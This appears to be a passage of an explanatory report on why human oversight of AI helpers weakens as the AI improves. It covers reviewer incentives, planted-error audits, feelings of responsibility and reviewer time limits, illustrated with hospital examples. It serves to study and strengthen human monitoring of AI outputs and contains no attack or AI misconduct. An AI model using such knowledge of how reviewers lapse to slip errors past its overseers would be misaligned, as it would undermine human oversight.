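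A run of good luck can be just as misleading. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do so again. One safe walk is very weak evidence about a rare danger, and so is a month in which nobody noticed the AI helper missing anything.

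De Véricourt and Gurkan showed mathematically that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are (cited in Qi and Wang, 2026, *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*). One reason is that supervisors explore too little. On the ward, exploring means checking some patients who probably don't need it, which is hard to justify to a carer who has other patients waiting.

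Qi and Wang also modelled what happens when people are wrong about how good the AI is. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project shared with an AI. Less effort per project lets the worker finish more projects but makes each one more likely to fail. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI improves the overall result. But a worker who overrates the AI may withdraw so much effort that a better AI makes the overall result worse.

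The same thing could happen on the invented ward. Suppose an upgrade raises the weaker helper's catch rate from 50% to 60%, and the carer is so impressed that they stop checking covered patients and spend the time on paperwork. Missed needs would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 per shift despite the upgrade.

Underrating the helper is usually less harmful in Qi and Wang's model. People who underrate it still benefit from a better AI, but not as much as they could. For example, a carer who ignored the better helper and spread 20 checks at random over all 30 patients would miss 0.2 needs per shift, four times as many as with the best schedule but fewer than the 0.5 without a helper.

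### Why careful reviewers cost more as AI improves

The ward example assumes that the carer makes every check they have time for. Economists have asked what it would take to keep people checking if they would rather not.

Suppose an employer hires a reviewer to approve or correct an AI's answers. Checking an answer carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and it always reveals any error. The employer can't see how carefully the reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for every answer that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns nine bonuses out of ten. Checking all ten answers takes $10 of effort and earns one more bonus, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. It has to be at least $100 if the AI is wrong one time in 100, and $1,000 if it is wrong one time in 1,000. The employer also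 has to pay the bonus for nearly every answer, because nearly every answer is right.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports their conclusion that an organisation may respond by delaying the AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know what to check. The child-protection workers in Colorado had something like this, since they knew the risk score left out the new report.

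Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment rule based only on how many answers are right. With a simple bonus, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate, as in the example. A more complicated rule might slow this growth, but the expected payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

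Ordinary spot checks often miss reviewers who approve the AI's answers without reading them, because most of those answers are right. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the employer examines ten answers, a reviewer who read none of them has about a 90% chance of a perfect record.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small, random share of cases where the employer already knows the right answer, it gives the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. Reviewers know how common the planted errors are but not which cases contain them. If checking a case takes $1 worth of effort and one case in 20 has a planted error, a $20 bonus makes checking worthwhile. The employer then pays an average of $1 per case in bonuses, whether the AI is otherwise wrong one time in ten or one time in 10,000.

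The planted errors have to look like the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them without checking properly. The employer can alter a correct answer or reuse a mistake that someone caught earlier. Yin and colleagues found that the method would reduce the budget needed for equally precise results by about 80% on data from an election survey and about 70% on data from a study of proteins. But their tests used a formula for how much effort reviewers would make, so they don't show how real people would respond.

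Carers differ from the reviewers imagined in these models. Hospitals pay most nurses for their hours, and most nurses care what happens to their patients. The models also exclude fines, whereas a nurse who misses something serious may lose their licence. In theory, a large enough penalty could keep a reviewer careful even when errors are rare, but people may not respond this way to a danger they seldom think about. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but its article includes no evidence from carers.

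Bastani and Cachon's reviewer checks less as the helper improves in order to save effort, which leaves the employer worse off. A carer concerned only with patients would also check less, but because the time would do more good elsewhere. The two would look the same in a log of checks, so a hospital that wants to tell them apart has to find out how its carers used the time they saved.

### Feeling responsible

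Carers may also keep checking because they feel responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this feeling changes when software limits what a person can do. In an online experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The available actions always included the right one in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

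Afterwards, participants left with a single action felt less responsible than those left with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants with one action also decided faster and made better choices, as expected when the AI had already removed the wrong actions. They could still reject the remaining action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions.

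This suggests that a hospital can narrow a clinician's options without weakening their sense of responsibility, as long as they still have a real choice. A doctor whose only practical option is to confirm the AI's recommendation may feel that the decision belongs to someone else. But the participants weren't carers, and no real drone was at risk. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they looked, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians who feel more responsible will check more carefully. In the Israeli study of nurses, accountability had very small links with missed care.

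### When reviewers run out of time

Reviewers have limited time, however well paid or conscientious they are. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes this limit with three quantities: the number of items that need review (V), the time each needs for a proper review (L) and the reviewers' total time (C). Reviewers can check everything properly only if V × L is no greater than C. Otherwise, they have to skip some items or rush them all.

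Suppose a doctor has an hour a day to review AI drafts, a proper review takes two minutes and catches any serious error, and 5% of drafts contain one. With 60 drafts a day, the doctor can review 30, so on average they catch 1.5 errors and miss 1.5. If the number of drafts doubles to 120, they still catch 1.5 but now miss 4.5. A hospital that counted only the errors its doctors caught would not notice the increase in missed errors.

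Naito cites evidence of the same problem from patent offices. When examiners were promoted and got less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were weaker on average.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling reviewers' time postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate would do more, because it roughly doubles the time left before the overload.

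This part of the argument doesn't apply to most of the wards discussed earlier. A ward with 30 beds has at most 30 patients however good its sensors become, and Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for a similar reason. The argument fits patients' messages better, since any patient can send more of them. The 153% rise in American patients' messages between 2020 and 2025 amounts to about 20% a year. If that continued, doubling doctors' time for messages would postpone an overload by less than four years. Child-protection hotlines also take reports from anyone, although workers there can dismiss many of them quickly.

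Even without growth, the limit matters on a ward. A hospital that cuts staff because an AI helper has saved time lowers C, and asking the remaining nurses to be more vigilant won't restore it.

### Audits, planted errors and limits on volume

Random audits are the best way to learn how often an AI helper fails. The ward in the example could learn a lot from ten random checks a shift, which would also find some patients in trouble. Audits are much weaker at keeping staff careful, because most of the cases they examine contain no error that staff could have missed.

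The closest test on carers was at Penda's Kenyan clinics, where clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved after managers began comparing each clinician's rate with those of colleagues. But Penda introduced coaching and public recognition at the same time, and the managers compared responses to warnings rather than the results of random audits, so the effect of audits alone is unknown.

Planted errors are better for finding out how carefully staff check. Researchers have used them with medical students prescribing drugs, doctors reviewing AI drafts and radiologists reading mammograms. Those experiments measured how many errors people missed, but didn't test whether staff who expect planted errors in their daily work catch more real ones. A hospital would need to know that before paying for planted errors.

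Checking a planted case also takes time from checking a real one. If the carer on the invented ward spent one of 20 checks on a planted case every shift, they would miss one more need about every 200 shifts with the better helper and every 40 with the weaker one. That loss is worth accepting if planted cases keep the carer's other checks careful. But a bonus for catching planted errors could draw effort away from unrewarded tasks, such as conversation and mouth care, which nurses already leave out first.

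The method suits scan reading better than bedside work. A hospital can add an old scan to a radiologist's list and remove it before it affects a patient, but it shouldn't send a nurse to a false emergency while a real patient waits. It could instead replay a past patient's ward sensor readings in a training session, although nurses would then know it was a test. Yin and colleagues add that employers who use such monitoring should pay fairly, be open about their policies and respect people's autonomy.

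In German breast screening, the AI checks the radiologist's reading afterwards, which reduces the need for human vigilance. This works only for problems the AI can detect, so the other remedies are still needed.

Limits on volume address the shortage of time directly. Naito proposes that institutions compare workload with error rates in their own records, keep workload below the point where errors begin to rise, and occasionally plant errors to check whether reviewers are getting worse. Naito's full design also makes large or numerous submissions wait longer. In a simulation based on assumed figures, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone, but the advantage usually disappeared if the effect faded within about six years. Nobody has tested the design on carers.

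A cap protects reviewers from overload, but whatever they don't get to has to wait. An inventor can keep the filing date of a patent application while it sits in a queue, but a child with diabetic ketoacidosis can't wait like that. Naito's design ranks submissions by features that a computer can count, such as length, to avoid spending time judging their content. A clinic would have to judge the content, because a short message may be urgent.

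Limiting what the helper produces would be safer than limiting what patients can ask for. For example, a hospital could have its software draft replies only to requests for appointments and repeat prescriptions. The hospital could test this by giving the restricted software to a random half of its doctors and comparing how many serious errors reached patients between the two groups.
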